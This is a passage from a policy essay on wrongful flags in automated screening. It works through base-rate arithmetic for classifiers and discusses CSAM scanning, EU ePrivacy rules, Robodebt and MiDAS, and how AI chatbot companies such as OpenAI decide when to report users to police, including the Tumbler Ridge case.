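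Omni Bridgeway argued that this was hindsight, because it had taken on the risk before anyone knew how the case would end. It estimated its initial exposure at no less than A$8.9 million. A funder that treats that sum as spent whatever happens needs about a one-in-four chance of success to break even on a A$35 million commission, compared with one in eight on A$71.25 million. A lower commission leaves more money for victims whose cases are funded, but funders may then turn down weaker cases. Beach accepted that probably no one else would have funded this case, but expected other funders to see it as an exception.

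*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the funder has appealed. If the funder wins, the extra money will come out of the compensation fund.

### Whether officials or vendors paid

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* states that the government settled without admitting liability, so no court has decided whether the five senior officials in the misfeasance claim broke the law. Beach thought that the government would easily have been held responsible for its officials' conduct. Holding the government responsible makes it easier for victims to get paid, but it also moves the cost from the officials to the public. Beach wrote that ministers had been "insulated and detached from the consequences" of the risks they took. The Mansfield Courier, a local newspaper, reported in late 2025 that Australia's National Anti-Corruption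 Commission was investigating six people over the scheme.

In the Netherlands, ministers faced political consequences when the government resigned, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. The government promised victims up to €30,000 each, but payments have been delayed. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, which only moved public money from one state body to another.

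Michigan refunded $20.8 million in 2017 and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action brought another $20 million in 2024, and a $55 million settlement for people who had to repay before their appeals were decided was awaiting final approval in April 2025. In one of the main lawsuits, the courts eventually dismissed the claims against individual state officials, and two of the contractors paid $120,000 and $60,000 to settle. The system had cost the state $47 million.

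A contract clause requiring the vendors to repay $500 for each wrong finding would have given them good reason to re-examine a sample of findings before sending out thousands more. MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, so if the audited error rate held for all of them, the clause would have cost the vendors about $18.6 million. They would have charged more to cover that risk, and could fairly have refused to pay for errors caused by the state's own damaged files.

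## Scanning private messages and AI conversations

Email providers, messaging apps and AI chatbot companies screen their users, mostly to find child sexual abuse and planned violence. A flagged user can lose their account or be visited by the police. Michigan could have written a penalty for wrong findings into its vendors' contracts, but no one is in a position to do that when a company screens its own users, because the company writes the rules, runs the classifier and hears the appeals.

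The evidence is also unusual because people wrote or sent it in private. The same message about killing someone may come from a would-be attacker, a crime novelist or a teenager venting about a teacher, and no document can prove that it was a joke.

### A billion users and 1,000 attackers

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Its classifier has 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it flags 900 of the attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 1.1 million.

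Staff can check the flags before anyone calls the police. The table assumes that reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and wrongly clear 20% of the attackers.

| Stage | Attackers | Innocent people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Classifier flags them | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Reviewers report them to police | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |

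At half an hour per flag, the reviews would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people, which a company with a billion users can easily afford. But reviewers may not be able to clear 99% of innocent people, because they mostly read the same text that the classifier processed. If they cleared only 90%, they would report 10,000 innocent people, and 7% of the reports would be correct. In either case, the company would miss 280 attackers, 100 whom the classifier didn't flag and 180 whom reviewers wrongly cleared.

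### Errors per message and per user

The 0.01% in this example is a rate per user, but a company that tests its classifier on single messages will measure a rate per message. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year and the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent messages, about 9.5% of innocent users will receive at least one wrongful flag that year, provided the errors are independent. That is 95 million people instead of 100,000. To keep the yearly rate per user at 0.01%, the classifier could wrongly flag only one innocent message in 10 million.

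Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some people often write about violence. The same 100 million wrongly flagged messages could come from a million novelists, historians and horror fans, each flagged 100 times.

Sensitivity can also be much higher per user than per message. A classifier that recognises only 5% of an attacker's incriminating messages has a 92% chance of catching at least one if the attacker sends 50. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looks for patterns within and across conversations because a single message may seem harmless on its own (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). This should help separate attackers from novelists, but it requires analysing more of what everyone has written.

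### Known images and new ones

Companies that scan for child sexual abuse material use two methods with very different error rates. To find known images, software reduces each picture to a short digital signature, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of pictures that a child protection organisation has verified. Like face matching, this task has a definite answer. Mistakes can still occur if the list includes a picture it shouldn't, or if two different pictures produce similar hashes.

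A machine-learning classifier used to find new abuse images has to assess pictures that nobody has checked. Whether a photograph is abusive may depend on why someone took it, which the picture may not show. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google, which closed his account, and he lost his email, family pictures and phone number. A police investigation found that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

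Other people have got their accounts back only through publicity. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and had restored three men's accounts after the BBC raised their cases. The EU's independent dispute bodies can do little in such cases, because in most disputes over suspended accounts the platforms do not give reviewers the content they need, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

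Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is even harder. Software has to infer one person's intentions and the other's age from text or patterns of contact. An uncle who messages his niece every evening may match the same pattern.

### What German police do with the reports

American companies send their reports of suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards those that concern other countries. Germany's federal police, the BKA (2025), received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them (52%) relevant under German criminal law. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) found from official replies that the BKA still receives more than 500 reports a day, about half of which concern nothing criminal.

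For German police, a report is therefore about as likely to be right as wrong, which is far better than in the chatbot example. The figure combines hash matches with classifier results, so we cannot tell from it which method causes the mistakes. Some of the 48% may be pictures that a company correctly identified as breaking its own rules or American law.

BKA staff sort the reports, so many of the false ones presumably go no further. Even then, strangers have looked at someone's private pictures, and the company may already have closed the account. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, objects that the false reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors in particular, the group the scanning is meant to protect.

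The reports also lead to cases. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that the agency had passed cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times, and that 75% of leads result in a suspect being identified. One case can combine many reports, so dividing 16,000 by 205,728 does not give the share of reports that led to a case. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with these reports. According to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*, Europol, the EU's police agency, handled 1.1 million such reports for 24 countries in 2025, and its director warned against letting the legal basis lapse. If a company misses an image, a child may be left with an abuser and has no way to complain about the miss.

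### EU law on voluntary scanning

EU privacy law forbids companies from monitoring private messages without users' consent. From 2021, a temporary exception let them scan for child abuse, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

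The BKA had predicted a drastic fall in reports, but by June it had seen only a slight one, which it could not link to the change in the law. Meister reasonably concludes that the exception was unnecessary. However, the small drop is weak evidence about the value of scanning, because the largest companies never stopped doing it.

In July the EU adopted a new exception that lasts until 3 April 2028. European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the text as voted, sets several conditions:

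- Companies may not use the exception for audio, or for messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read.
- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images do not need this check.
- Users must be able to complain, and companies must tell anyone whose account they block how to seek redress.
- Companies must publish the number and proportion of false positives for each technology, within six months of the rules taking effect and then every January.

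Human review is therefore required where the software is weakest, but reviewers can still make mistakes. A Google reviewer who looked at the San Francisco father's photographs without seeing the nurse's request for them would have had little reason to clear him.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, which critics call "Chat Control". *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026), a community news site's summary of leaked documents, reports the positions as of 1 December. The EU's institutions have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators would allow searches only for known images, only against specific users, and only with prior approval. Their proposal would replace screening with investigation, so most users would no longer risk a wrongful flag,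 but it would miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects.

### How AI companies look for threats

OpenAI screens ChatGPT conversations with automated tools, including classifiers, AI reasoning models and hash matching, which flag possible breaches of its rules. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI informs the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal to OpenAI.

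OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. According to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025), in September 2025 the company did not report them to the police, to protect their privacy, but directed them to helplines. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if staff see signs of acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations.

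Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, described a similar system in August 2025. Its classifiers can change how Claude responds during a conversation, and Anthropic may warn users or close their accounts. The company also compares uploaded images with hashes of known abuse material. In that description, Anthropic did not explain when it would contact the police.

These arrangements create risks of their own. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop someone from typing threats in another person's name so that armed police raid the victim's home. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would have trouble spotting this, because the text would read as a clear threat.

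### The Tumbler Ridge account

In OpenAI's best-known failure, its automated system correctly flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company banned it. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained that the system had detected the account and that staff had considered telling the police, but only closed the account because they had not seen "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened another account, which OpenAI found after police released her name.

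The software and the reviewers both identified a problem, but the case fell below OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. OpenAI has since loosened that threshold, because a user may be close to violence without mentioning a target, a method and a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it now. Some of the changes seem to date from before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have found this case in time by rechecking old bans against the new criteria, which would have meant reviewing only people it had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

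British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*'s reporting, says the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested it. The province wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history.

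In December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits brought by the province, victims and their families. It argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn about a patient who threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot did not simply assist her. They also suggest that the conversations contained many warning signs, although ChatGPT can refuse requests that have nothing to do with violence.

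A therapist knows their patients and has perhaps a few dozen, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. This is a good reason not to apply the therapist's duty to OpenAI in full, but a weaker one in a case where trained staff had already singled out an account and discussed whether to report it.

### When a report to the police is worth making

Suppose an unnecessary police visit costs the user and the police £500 between them, and an attack that kills eight people costs £16 million, or £2 million a life. If a visit would prevent one attack in ten, then under the expected-cost rule, reporting someone is worthwhile when the chance that they will attack is above about 1 in 3,200.

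In the example with a billion users, 0.9% of the people the classifier flags are planning an attack. Most people who plan violence probably never carry it out. If one in 100 does, the chance that a flagged person will attack is only about 1 in 11,000, which is too low to justify a visit. If reviewers approve the flag, the chance rises to about 1 in 240, which is easily high enough. So the case for reporting people would fail if reviewers approved every flag.

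Whether reporting someone to the police does more good than harm depends just as much on how the police behave. If officers arrive with guns drawn and the average wrongful visit does £10,000 of harm, the chance of an attack has to be above 1 in 160, and even the reviewed cases fall short. Police who first check whether the person owns weapons or has made threats before could reduce the harm and make their visits more likely to be justified, since the company has no access to that information.

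The £500 figure leaves out the harm to people who stop confiding in chatbots. Some users tell a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts that they have told nobody else, and the reply may direct them to a doctor. If fear of a police report led one user in 10,000 to keep quiet, that would be 100,000 people, 100 times as many as the reviewers wrongly report. Nobody has measured this effect. Attackers may also keep quiet, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they type. Screening would then catch fewer attackers but still flag innocent people.

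OpenAI does not weigh all these costs. Until the lawsuits, a missed attack did the company little harm except to its reputation, while every report to the police risked offending a customer, so it had reason to set its threshold for reporting users too high. If courts make AI companies pay for missed attacks and nobody makes them pay for wrongful reports, they will have reason to report almost anyone. Police would then have to investigate more reports and would visit more users. If OpenAI wins, the families and the taxpayers of British Columbia will continue to bear the cost of the missed attack.

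### Adults whom the system takes for children

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day it is used. Users it judges to be minors get a version with tighter limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults mistaken for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie or, if necessary, an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

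Minors are common enough among users that even a mediocre system can have fairly high precision. Suppose 100 million of a billion users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 90 million minors and 45 million adults, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched the system, so the real numbers could be better or worse.

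The correction is quick, but it puts the burden of proof on the adult. A selfie may not be enough to show that a 19-year-old is an adult. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, software that estimates age from a face was off by an average of 3.1 years on one set of photographs, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. Someone who fails the selfie check has to submit an identity document, and the copy could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which Discord had collected to handle appeals about age.

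An adult who does not want to take that risk can stay on the restricted version, which for most people is a small loss. It matters more to someone who writes crime fiction or wants to discuss their own sex life. The system can also mistake a 15-year-old for an adult, and then the child gets none of the protections. Minors are unlikely to complain about this, so the company will hear mostly about adults mistaken for minors, and relying on complaints alone would lead it to flag too few people.

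### Figures that companies leave out

OpenAI's April statement contains none of the numbers needed to judge its screening for violence. It does not give the number of users its tools flag, the share of flags that staff dismiss, the number of people the company reports to the police, or the number of those reports that police found groundless. It also omits how many banned users appeal and how many win. Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts and successful appeals, which are useful but cannot show how many bans were wrong.

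OpenAI could publish the dismissal rate and the number of police reports without helping attackers, but a user who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. In February O'Leary promised to work with Canada on transparency about reports to the police. The statement two months later described the procedure in some detail but included no totals.

The EU's new rules will make message services publish their false positives from early 2027, but the rules cover communication between people, so conversations with a chatbot probably fall outside them. Even for messages, the duty may not be enough. Companies also had to report on their scanning under the old exception, but the European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, as quoted in *Chat control evaluation report*, an analysis by Breyer, a critic. To learn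 how often each method is wrong, regulators would need every company to count errors the same way and the police to tell companies which reports led nowhere.
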